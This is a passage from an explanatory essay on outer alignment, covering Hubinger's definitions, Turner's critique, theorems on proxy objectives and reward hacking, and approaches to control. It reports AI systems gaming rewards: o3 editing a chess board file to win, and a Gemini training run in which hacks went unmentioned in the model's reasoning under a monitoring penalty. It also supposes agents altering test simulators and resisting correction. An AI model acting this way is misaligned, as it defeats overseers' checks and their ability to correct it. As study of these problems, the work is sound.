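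Human approval is a less obviously flawed objective. Suppose a person asks an AI to fix a fault in a program and rates its work from 0 to 10. Fixing the fault scores 9. Hiding it and adding a reassuring account of how thoroughly the AI tested everything scores 10 if the rater can't tell that the fault is still there. The designers wanted the fault fixed, so the objective doesn't match their intention. If people would judge the hidden fault dangerous, the objective also fails the 2020 test, because the highest-scoring model hides the fault. If the rater always finds hidden faults and gives them 0, fixing the fault is the best policy and this particular problem goes away. Whether approval is outer aligned therefore depends on the rater and on the most persuasive work that any model could submit, which may be far more persuasive than anything the rater has seen.

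For this reason Hubinger prefers objectives whose optimum people can describe. One proposal in the overview trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and repeats this as the model improves. The perfect imitator would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Such a tree might still go wrong, depending on who is in it and what instructions they follow, but it would consist of people, whereas nobody knows what the perfect approval-seeker would look like. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that many prediction tasks are also outer aligned at optimum.

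In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) describes outer alignment in terms close to the approval case, as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. When a person can read a record of what a system did and tell whether it was bad, developers have a ground truth to train on, but with a smarter system they may not. In November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had not really encountered this problem yet, because people could still follow what models were doing. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode".

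Programs can check some work that people can't follow. For example, if a system writes a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read but is in a form a computer can check, its designers can train the system on the result of the check. The difficulty Hubinger describes is greatest for work that neither a person nor a program can check, such as advice on how to run a country.

A third case came from a reader of the 2020 definitions, who imagined a robot whose goal is to beat a person at chess. A weak robot only looks for good moves, and nobody objects to anything it does. A more capable robot with the same goal works out how to drug its opponent's tea. If a win is worth one point and the robot wins 60 per cent of fair games but 99 per cent of games against a drugged opponent, drugging the tea raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.99.

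The reader wanted to know whether an aligned goal must be safe only at the system's actual strength or at any strength. Hubinger revised the definition of intent alignment to refer to the optimal policy for the goal. The weak robot then already fails the definition if drugging is among the things a robot in its position could do, even though it has never harmed anyone. This helps detect trouble early, but it can seem too strict because it faults a weak system for what a more capable one with the same goal might do.

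A reply to Leong's *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024) takes the other side. On this view, an objective is good enough if things would go sufficiently well when one particular AI, with its actual abilities and opportunities, maximized it as well as it could. Designers then don't have to write an objective that would be good enough however capable the AI was. They can also have the AI help judge its own work, which might be sound for that AI and no other. The drawback is that designers must test the same objective again after every upgrade, since the chess objective is good enough for the weak robot but not for the same robot with a better planner.

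### What a perfect score covers

The 2020 definition depends on the idea of a model that performs optimally, and most of the technical objections concern what this means.

One objection concerns memorization. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 questions and simply stores the correct answers in a table. Its training score is perfect, but it may answer question 1,001 with anything, including instructions for poisoning a neighbour. If "optimal" means optimal on the training questions, this model is optimal and dangerous. Since somebody could build such a table for any objective, no objective could ever be outer aligned. Hubinger replied that an optimal model must do as well as possible on every input it is ever given, in use as well as in training, so the poisoning instructions would spoil its score. The critic was only half satisfied, since a table that covered every question anyone actually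 asked would still not seem to have good intentions, or any intentions at all. That hardly matters for safety, because the table would answer all of those questions properly.

The reply creates another difficulty. If situations outside training count, the objective must assign them the right scores, but it may not assign them any. For example, a reward for reaching a door is well defined in a maze, but outside the maze the agent will meet car doors, cat flaps and paintings of doors, and its designers never decided whether those count. Hubinger conceded that the concept of outer alignment begins to break down where the reward isn't well defined over the whole world. This concession is serious because a powerful general-purpose system will spend much of its time in situations its designers didn't foresee. The designers could extend the objective as new cases turn up, but each extension would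 change the objective being tested.

Another critic argued that no loss function can pass. For any optimal model, there could be a second one that gives the same answers but first breaks into the operating system of the computer it runs on. A loss function that scores only the answers gives both models the same score, so a dangerous model is among the optimal ones. Hubinger responded by counting every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output, including break-ins. That blocks the argument only if the loss function also penalizes what happens in those extra channels. Most loss functions score only the printed answer, so they still fail.

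### Whose fault is a bad generalization?

When a system goes wrong in a new situation, researchers often disagree about whether to call the failure outer or inner. Someone gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz that described the same scenario twice, with more information the second time. A majority classed the failure as outer misalignment after the first description, and almost all classed it as inner after the second.

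The red-door example shows how the disagreement arises. By Hubinger's definitions the objective was right, so the failure is one of inner alignment if the agent is a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise one of objective robustness, the broader category. A second school points out that no agent could have scored higher on the training mazes, and blames whoever supplied a thousand mazes with no blue doors. If choosing the data is part of choosing the objective, the failure is outer. A third school calls any catastrophic failure to generalize an inner one, whether or not the system contains a search.

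The second view usefully directs attention to something engineers can fix, but it makes nearly every failure an outer alignment failure. No training environment is identical to the world, and the most worrying cases are those in which an AI gains powers it never had in training. Defenders of the second view have accepted that the generalization problem could be treated separately and called robustness, which brings their view close to Hubinger's scheme again.

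Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) classifies failures by cause instead. A system is shaped by the scores it received in training and by its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The score a designer would have given in a new situation can't have influenced the system, because the designer never gave it. A failure is outer if incorrect training scores were the main cause and inner if inductive biases were. By this standard the red-door failure is inner, since every score was correct. Yet the obvious fix is to add some blue doors to the training data and leave the inductive biases alone, so an engineer can't tell from the category what to fix.

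Classifying by cause also doesn't help much with mixed cases. If raters wrongly approve of flattery in 3 answers out of 10,000 and the AI becomes a flatterer, it is unclear whether those three scores are the main cause, or whether 300 would be. Engineers could correct the scores, train again and see whether the flattery disappears, but this would be expensive for a large system, and there is no natural number at which the wrong scores become the main cause.

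Leong traces part of the confusion to the difference between narrow and general AI. A question-answering system that gains points for correct answers and loses them for wrong ones might kidnap people and force them to ask it lots of easy questions. This looks like a failure of outer alignment, because a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented it. But nobody writing a quiz program would think to include that penalty, and many people feel that the scoring was right for quizzes and the system should have learned the rest, so it also looks like an inner failure. If the system were a general AI that could do anything a person could, its objective would clearly need to cover kidnapping. Leong's remedy is to decide in advance which dangers the reward function must handle and which the training process must. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary between outer and inner alignment a division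 of labour, which different teams can draw differently.

A commenter on the same post thinks people confuse outer and inner misalignment, as names for threats, with outer and inner alignment, as names for the two halves of a plan for building safe AI. Someone can take the threat of inner misalignment seriously and deal with it without solving inner alignment, for example by limiting what the AI can do.

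### Turner's case against the split

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to plan on writing a loss function that captures very precisely what people want, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that each step either is needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

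Suppose people want diamonds, and the objective they give an AI is a clever judge's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An AI that is perfectly inner aligned to this objective cares about the estimate. If one plan makes 100 diamonds and the judge estimates 100, while another makes none but its description misleads the judge into estimating 10,000, the AI will choose the second. The more exactly it has adopted the objective, the harder it looks for the judge's errors. Turner is 95 per cent confident that such objectives always have errors to find, because there are astronomically many possible plans and a superintelligence would be searching them. The designers therefore need a judge that the AI can't trick, even though the objective they chose makes the AI try to trick it. Turner advises them to make an AI that cares about diamonds instead of the estimate.

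A related argument is that when an objective exists as a physical device, tampering can always make the device report a higher number than it reports when things go well. Building in a penalty for tampering doesn't solve this. Say an honest AI earns 10 points a day for 1,000 days, or 10,000 in all. An AI that tampers on the first day loses 500 points, but the altered device then reports 1,000 a day for the remaining 999 days, for a total of 998,500. The argument is sound for an AI that values the reported number over the long run. It doesn't apply to an objective defined as the quantity of diamonds in the world, since tampering makes no diamonds, but training can't use that quantity directly because it needs a device that reports numbers.

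Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. Each score changes the system's internal circuits a little, and the resulting circuits determine what it does later. The loss function doesn't have to state the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats would be wrong as a statement of what the trainer wants, since the trainer has no particular wish for lifted paws, but they still help teach the dog to stand.

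Turner's other evidence comes from people. The brain has reward circuitry that responds to things such as sugar, and learning shapes people's values partly through it. Yet people drink artificially sweetened coffee, and soldiers have given up any future reward by throwing themselves on grenades to save their friends. Turner also cites a grim case of someone who did pursue the reward signal itself. A woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain discovered that the current was pleasurable, spent whole days pressing the button, and lost interest in her husband and children. So the only values known to be compatible with human life arose in creatures that are not inner aligned to their reward circuitry, and insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced such values.

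This is suggestive, but brains and AI systems learn differently, and Turner doesn't put great weight on it. Turner estimates that it provides about one bit of evidence, which is enough to double the odds that the outer/inner plan is wrong. A reader who started at even odds would move to two to one against the plan.

The best reply is that Turner frees designers from having to write an impossible objective but doesn't give them an easier task. They control the reward function directly but influence the AI's values only indirectly. If the reward doesn't determine what the AI cares about, as one reader of the essay observed, then designers have even less control than they thought, and alignment looks harder. Turner accepts that learning to produce the right values is the central unsolved problem. The essay does establish that a flawed objective need not be fatal, because a system can turn out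 better than its score suggests. That is a reason to stop treating a perfect objective as a precondition of safety, though it doesn't show that any particular system is safe. Turner doubts that any human has ever been disposed to behave adequately in every possible situation and concludes that people shouldn't demand this of an AI. Someone who wants a guarantee could take the same observation as a reason not to give unlimited power to any human or anything with human-like values.

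Turner accepts that ordinary thinking about rewards is fine for chess, where a program can recognize a win exactly and designers may as well reward it. That holds as long as the system can only output moves and can't affect anything outside the game.

Hubinger has since moved partway towards this position. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger calls it "our biggest mistake" that the terminology presumes one right way to build an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. The two also discussed an AI that learns to fetch gold coins from mazes while a person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button. The AI could fool that person with a fake display, so the objective is hopeless as a target for a superintelligence. But if training produces an AI that simply likes gold coins, this flaw is harmless, because the AI has no reason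 to fake the display. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed but expected that designers would in practice need many more scores, some to rule out an AI that likes silver coins just as much and possibly some to discourage the AI from deceiving them during training.

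## What happens when a capable machine pursues a slightly wrong objective

An objective that is not outer aligned may do no harm while the machine is weak, as with the vacuum cleaner that can't empty its own bin. The same mismatch could do more damage as machines get better at pursuing their objectives.

### Ten units and two goods

Suppose a council has ten units of money to split between roads and clinics. If roads get x units and clinics get y, the split is worth √x + √y to the town, so each further unit spent on either adds less than the one before. The council lets a machine decide the split and scores it on x alone, because road repairs are easy to count and the benefits of clinics are not.

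| Roads (the proxy) | Clinics | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the council has neglected its roads and the split starts at 2 and 8, the machine does some good at first. The proxy and the true value rise together until the split is even. Moving one more unit to roads then lowers the true value by only 0.02, which nobody would notice. Moving all five remaining units lowers it by 1.31, and the last unit accounts for 0.84 of that. The proxy rises by exactly one point per unit throughout, so the score doesn't show where to stop.

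A machine that can move only a unit or two is therefore harmless with this proxy. One that can move everything does harm, though the town still keeps 71 per cent of the best possible value. The harm depends on what people want as well as on the proxy. If the town needed both goods, so that a split was worth √(x × y), moving one unit from an even split would lower the value from 5 to 4.90, and moving all five would lower it to zero.

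### When leaving something out is ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an omission of this kind leads to unlimited harm. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing one may require reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

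Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could raise its score by trading a little of it for more of an attribute in the objective, so the state would not have been final.

By the second theorem, whichever incomplete proxy people chose, the robot will eventually push them below any given level of well-being, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people stay at a given level of well-being. The council's loss stops where it does because spending on clinics can't go below zero.

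They illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.07 of each scored attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, every choice of two attributes as the proxy eventually left people worse off than at the start.

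In this model, harm is certain if the conditions hold, but the conditions are strong. The proxy never changes, the robot never stops, and whatever the designers left out always competes for resources with what they included. The theorem would not apply if the designers left out something the robot gained nothing by sacrificing.

### Proxies that nobody can game

Designers might hope to find a simplified proxy that stays safe however hard a machine pushes on it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave an exact definition of what they would need. Write J₁(π) for the expected score of a policy π on the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected true value. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

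J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

The robot with three rooms to clean shows how hard this is to achieve. Its proxy of one point per room was safe when the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen were 1, 1.5 and 2, but that assumed the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 2. Cleaning the attic every time and the bedroom one time in ten scores 1.1 on average and is worth only 1.15, yet the proxy ranks it higher.

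The paper proves that this always happens when the robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, with two exceptions. Either one reward is the same for every policy, which makes it useless as a guide, or the two rewards rank all policies identically, which means the proxy isn't a simplification. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, some small change of behaviour nearly always raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

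With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, provided the policies do not all lie on one line when described by how often they take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the earlier result. It also proves a similar impossibility result for machines that plan using an imperfect model of the world, and finds no comparable exception for finite lists in that case.

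This shows only that a proxy could mislead. Skalse and colleagues' definition treats a drop of a millionth in true value the same as a disaster, and it includes pairs of policies that training would never come near. They call the definition conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimization.

### One bad state among a million

In the model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world without limit. The agent's values count as catastrophic if this optimization always drives human value to the lowest possible level.

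One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn, and they crash). An agent could match the first three ratings exactly but rate the crash at 1.0, and it would then choose the crash.

With more switches, a test based on how often an agent agrees with people becomes nearly useless against this. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so an agent can agree with people on 99.9999 per cent of them and still prefer the worst one to all others. Cross and colleagues prove that when people rate no state as perfect, the test excludes catastrophic agents only if it allows no disagreement at all. When some states are perfect, the test can allow some disagreement. If 9 out of 100 states are perfect, an agent must disagree about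 at least 10 to be catastrophic, since it has to undervalue all nine and overvalue a terrible one. In a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic agent can pass the test no matter how strict it is, because its values can match human ones everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state.

Nobody has shown that training would produce such a spike. Cross and colleagues say their construction "is not particularly natural" and that proxies passing a strict test would mostly be well aligned. To calculate a probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each set of values. They suggest assuming that simpler values are more likely, but the answer would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

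Cross and colleagues also respond to a reviewer named Neth, who criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell by pointing out that a proxy might count everything people care about and only simplify how it matters. They prove that such a proxy can still take people to the worst point on the frontier, but no lower. The frontier is the set of states where nobody can have more of one attribute without having less of another.

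In the council's case, the worst points on the frontier give everything to one good and are worth 3.16. Suppose the council scores the machine on both goods but counts roads double. If the score is 2√x + √y, the machine chooses 8 and 2, and the town keeps 95 per cent of the best value. If the score is 2x + y, the machine puts everything into roads, just as it did when the council forgot the clinics. Both scores double the weight on roads, but only the first reflects that people get less from each further unit. So including every attribute in the score limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that the damage is small.

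### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove the stronger claim that people should expect catastrophe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the machine achieves them. Such objectives are attractive because designers can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

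Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a robot that doesn't know how to act with one that doesn't know what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward does far more damage, because it knows how to rearrange the world but does so for a purpose nobody shares. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

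They then ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to keep a fully informed maximizer above the threshold. The answer is at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))] bits,

where s is the safety threshold, b is roughly what people would get from a maximizer with a blindly chosen objective, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. The part in brackets grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives.

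If s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bracketed terms come to about 4 bits, so the designer must supply about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could manage. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they assume much larger quantities. For an agent that maintains a firm's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

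It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how bad a blackout is in one city reveals nothing about a blackout in the next. Neither people nor trained systems reason like that. A second theorem allows groups whose outcomes are all equally good. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be either all attainable or all out of reach, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

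Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. They concede that people can patch any particular failure once they know about it, but say the difficulty is listing every failure in advance.

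Under the theorem's assumptions, catastrophe is the expected result, not just a possible one. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment fully and actually maximizes the objective. But companies usually stop training early and then freeze the system, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen system is not explicitly maximizing anything when people use it. Turner's point that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal also applies here.

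### Gamed rewards in real systems

Engineers have long collected cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way nobody wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a robot that appeared to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. The paper also describes experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some of them, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, much as it does at the bottom of the council's table.

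Language models now do this in more open-ended tasks. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

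The instruction to win was a proxy in the same sense as a training objective, because it left out the condition that the moves be legal. The newer model cheated more, as the claim about capability predicts, but this is weak evidence for the claim. The models also differed in their training, and one percentage is for successful tampering while the other is for attempts. The task left no honest way to win, and a model that cheats in that situation might well play fairly against a weaker opponent.

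Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. The engineers wanted fewer shortcuts, but a model could also avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut and not writing about it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less common over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 per cent, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

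Anyone who judged this run by what the model wrote would have thought it was going well. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused the additional hacking. The result also comes from one small run that didn't lead to a production model.

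These cases are mostly minor. Editing a file in a chess game, for example, harms no one. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported a broader effect, in which models that had learned to game rewards in training went on to misbehave on other tasks. None of the theorems covers this, because they concern the harm a machine does by pursuing a flawed score, not how that score changes its behavior on other tasks.

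### Stopping early

If the harm comes from strong optimization, designers can limit how hard the machine optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work for an agent that is rewarded for raising the proxy and penalized for departing from a default way of behaving. However small the amount of information about people's preferences, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the default when optimized at a suitable strength. The theorem requires only that some default policies be better than others. Companies already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during later training.

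The theorem doesn't specify the right strength. The council would do best to stop the machine at five units, but to find that number, the council would have to measure the benefit of clinics, and it chose the proxy to avoid doing that.

Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which choose a good action instead of searching for the best. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of actions as ranked by the proxy. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous. Even if all the disastrous actions are in the top tenth, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in 100,000 times, whereas a maximizer chooses one every time if it ranks first. This protection depends on ordinary actions being safe, and it weakens as the designer asks for better results, since picking from the top thousandth raises that maximum to one in a thousand. A machine that makes a million such choices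 would also probably choose a disastrous action eventually.

Restraint also has a drawback, because a machine that stays close to what people already do will provide fewer of the benefits that made them want a more capable one.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it.

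Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the machine first shows the plan to a person who knows which case it is and will reject the plan if it is bad, the expected value is 8. The machine therefore does better by its own standards if it lets the person decide. A machine certain that the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking.

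The machine has less reason to ask if people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability q, asking is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), which is more than 4 only if q is above two-thirds. A machine that thinks people are less reliable than that will go ahead without them. It will also stop deferring as it becomes more confident about what people want, which is dangerous if it has learned the wrong thing.

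Crude guesses can be useful if the machine is uncertain about them. Suppose the council's machine thinks that either √x or √y is the whole of what people want, and gives each an even chance. Both guesses are wrong, but the machine maximizes their average and so chooses the even split, which is correct. If it gives the first guess 90 per cent, it spends almost everything on roads, and the town gets 3.49. If it has never considered that clinics might matter, the town gets 3.16 again. Russell's proposal therefore leaves designers with part of the specification problem, because they must choose the range of possibilities the machine starts with. That range is easier to get right than one exact objective, because it only has to include the truth, but a designer who overlooked clinics in the objective may overlook them here too.

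### Several requirements instead of one score

The council could also drop the single score and require that each good get at least 4 units. The worst permitted split is then 6 and 4, which is worth 4.45. These two rough limits protect nearly all of the value without specifying the best split.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops this idea into a theory. It describes what people want as a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of failure, set of situations and threshold for what is acceptable. A system that meets a requirement gets no extra credit for exceeding it.

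A self-driving car shows why the thresholds matter. Engineers often train such a car to predict what human drivers do. Suppose a new version lowers its error by 0.001 in each of 9,999 routine scenes, but in the one scene with a hazard it gives only a 50% probability to avoiding the obstacle, which adds about 0.7 to the error. Its total error still falls by more than 9, so it counts as an improvement by that measure, even though it would fail a separate requirement for hazards.

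They prove two main kinds of result. One concerns testing a finished system on requirements that engineers draw at random from the population. For example, engineers could test it on 600 requirements, with 35 fresh examples of each. If the system violates more than 1 per cent of the population by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 600 tests. The calculation holds however the system works inside, but only if the system behaves in the tests as it will in use. The 1 per cent that it might still violate could also include the requirements that matter most.

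The other concerns training. Engineers train a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements the last one failed. They then combine the models into a mixture that picks one at random each time someone uses it. On average, the mixture meets every requirement used in training if a single model could meet them all with some room to spare and each round of training comes close to the best available model.

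Neither result implies that a system trained on some requirements will meet others it has never seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open, along with how to choose a population of requirements that captures what people want. They don't prove that catastrophe is likely or that their method prevents it. Their method is a way to find out how far a system falls short of requirements that somebody has written down.

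### Correcting the objective later

The theorems about ruin apply to an objective that people set once and don't revise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to writing a contract that covers every eventuality. People rarely attempt that, and often write an incomplete contract that they expect to renegotiate when they know more. The paper argues that specifying a perfect reward is likewise "routinely not possible", and that researchers should design for the mismatch that remains.

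Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, renegotiating the proxy at regular intervals, based on the state of the world, lets the robot produce value for the person even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves in between. The council could do this by checking after every unit and scoring the machine on whichever good the town has less of. Starting from an even split, the town would never fall below 4.45, whereas each proxy leads to 3.16 if left in place.

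*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to repair a proxy and proves that the repaired proxy isn't hackable when comparing only the policy that scores best on it with a trusted reference policy. If the best-scoring policy beats the reference on the repaired proxy, it is no worse than the reference on the true objective. This guarantee is far weaker than safety for all policies, which Skalse and colleagues showed to be practically unattainable, but it covers the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to replace the reference policy.

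People can correct the problem only if they notice it in time. In Google's training run, the feedback itself made shortcuts harder to see. In the council's case, a review that comes only after the clinics have closed will be too late to prevent any of the loss, and reopening them may cost more than keeping them open would have.

The machine may also have a reason to prevent the correction. If its proxy counts only roads and it has already given them all ten units, switching to a proxy that restores the even split would lower its score by five points under the current one. Cross and colleagues fear that a machine maximizing a flawed objective would try to get around people's attempts to change it, and they think a quantilizer might be easier to redirect.

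## How the control problem and outer alignment relate

People might solve the control problem in several ways, and outer alignment is one step in one of them. For example, the town council that reviews its machine after every unit of spending avoids harm without finding an objective that captures what the town wants. So people can be safe from a machine even if its objective is wrong. A machine trained on the right objective can still endanger them if it learns a different goal.

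### Where outer alignment fits

Bostrom's two routes to control are limiting what a machine can do and shaping what it aims at. When the online reading group discussed whether there were others, a commenter on *Superintelligence 13* argued that an agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the act will serve it. Changing its behaviour therefore requires changing the goal, changing how the agent works things out, or changing the world so that different acts serve the same goal. The remaining possibility is to build something very capable that isn't an agent.

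Laws and punishments change the world in this sense, and the economist Robin Hanson relies on them most. Hanson argues that people trust their neighbours because the same institutions bind them all, not because they have checked that their neighbours share their values. On this view, it matters most that AIs keep the peace through human institutions. Bostrom answers that legal and economic sanctions work only when there is a balance of power, so they can't restrain a machine that is already stronger than everyone who might enforce them.

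Designers can also shape a machine's motives. They can write out its goals or rules in full, give it modest ambitions, or tell it to work out what people would have wanted after long reflection. Or they can start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a copy of a human brain running on a computer, and make it more intelligent. Outer alignment becomes a problem only when designers train a system on an objective. Nobody has to choose an objective for a copied brain, though its owners would still have to worry about whether its motives would stay acceptable as it became more intelligent. In contrast, someone training a spam filter has to choose an objective but has no control problem.

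The terms fit together like this:

- The control problem: how people can stay safe from more capable machines and still benefit from them
  - Capability control: limit what the machine can do
  - Motivation selection: shape what it aims at
    - without training on an objective, for example by copying a human brain
    - by training on an objective, which usually raises two questions
      - Outer alignment: does the objective match what the designers want?
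      - Inner alignment: does the trained system pursue that objective?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that training might produce good values without an objective that expresses them, so a designer could choose an AI's motives through training without ever achieving outer alignment.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats the control problem as one kind of value-alignment problem, because people value being in control and a machine that escapes their control is out of line with their values. This reverses the nesting above but is compatible with it, because LaCroix counts almost any way in which a system departs from what people want as a value-alignment problem, including racial bias and reasoning that nobody can inspect. Outer alignment is only the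 part that concerns a badly specified objective.

LaCroix also holds that value alignment comes before control, because even a narrow program can have the wrong objective, whereas control becomes a problem only with much stronger systems. In LaCroix's reading of Wiener's conditional, if people haven't solved the control problem by the time such a system exists, they had better have solved value alignment. That makes alignment a substitute for control, but LaCroix adds in a footnote that it is an incomplete one, because a machine that can change its own values may start with the right ones and lose them.

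### When the objective seemed to be everything

For years much of the writing on the subject treated specifying the right goal as nearly the whole problem. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this, which has four premises:

1. No outside constraint will hold a superintelligence.
2. No internal rule, such as a ban on lying, will limit how hard it pursues its long-term goals.
3. It will not let people correct those goals or switch it off.
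4. If the goals are even slightly wrong, pursuing them to the extreme leads to a future with almost no value.

The goals must therefore be exactly right from the start. Carlsmith calls this standard "complete alignment", meaning that the machine fully shares the values people would endorse if they could reflect without limit.

Carlsmith takes none of the four premises for granted. He expects that limiting a superintelligence's options and giving it rules about how it may act will both help. He also thinks people shouldn't give up on being able to correct it, and he finds the most extreme version of the fourth premise counterintuitive. The argument needs all four premises. If people can correct the superintelligence, for instance, they can start with a roughly right goal and improve it, as the council did.

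A simpler reason for concentrating on the goal was that people often imagined designers writing it directly into the machine. Bostrom gives the example of a machine told to maximize pleasure. It might fill the universe with the simplest circuits that meet its definition of pleasure, because that is the efficient way to do it. If the definition is slightly wrong, those circuits may feel nothing. The problem in this example is entirely in what the designers wrote. When designers train a machine instead, they write a score, and the machine gets whatever goal the training produces.

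Hubinger and colleagues made this difference explicit in 2019. They called the older problem, in which designers only need to specify good goals, "outer alignment", and distinguished it from inner alignment. If designers can't reliably prevent training from producing mesa-optimizers, which are systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own, they will need some solution to both problems. Outer alignment was therefore introduced as only one part of alignment, though people now sometimes use the term to mean the whole.

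### Building the right system, and fixing the wrong one

Engineers had a way of dividing up the problem before 2019. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the basis of an open letter that collected nearly 7,000 signatures, sorted the research by asking:

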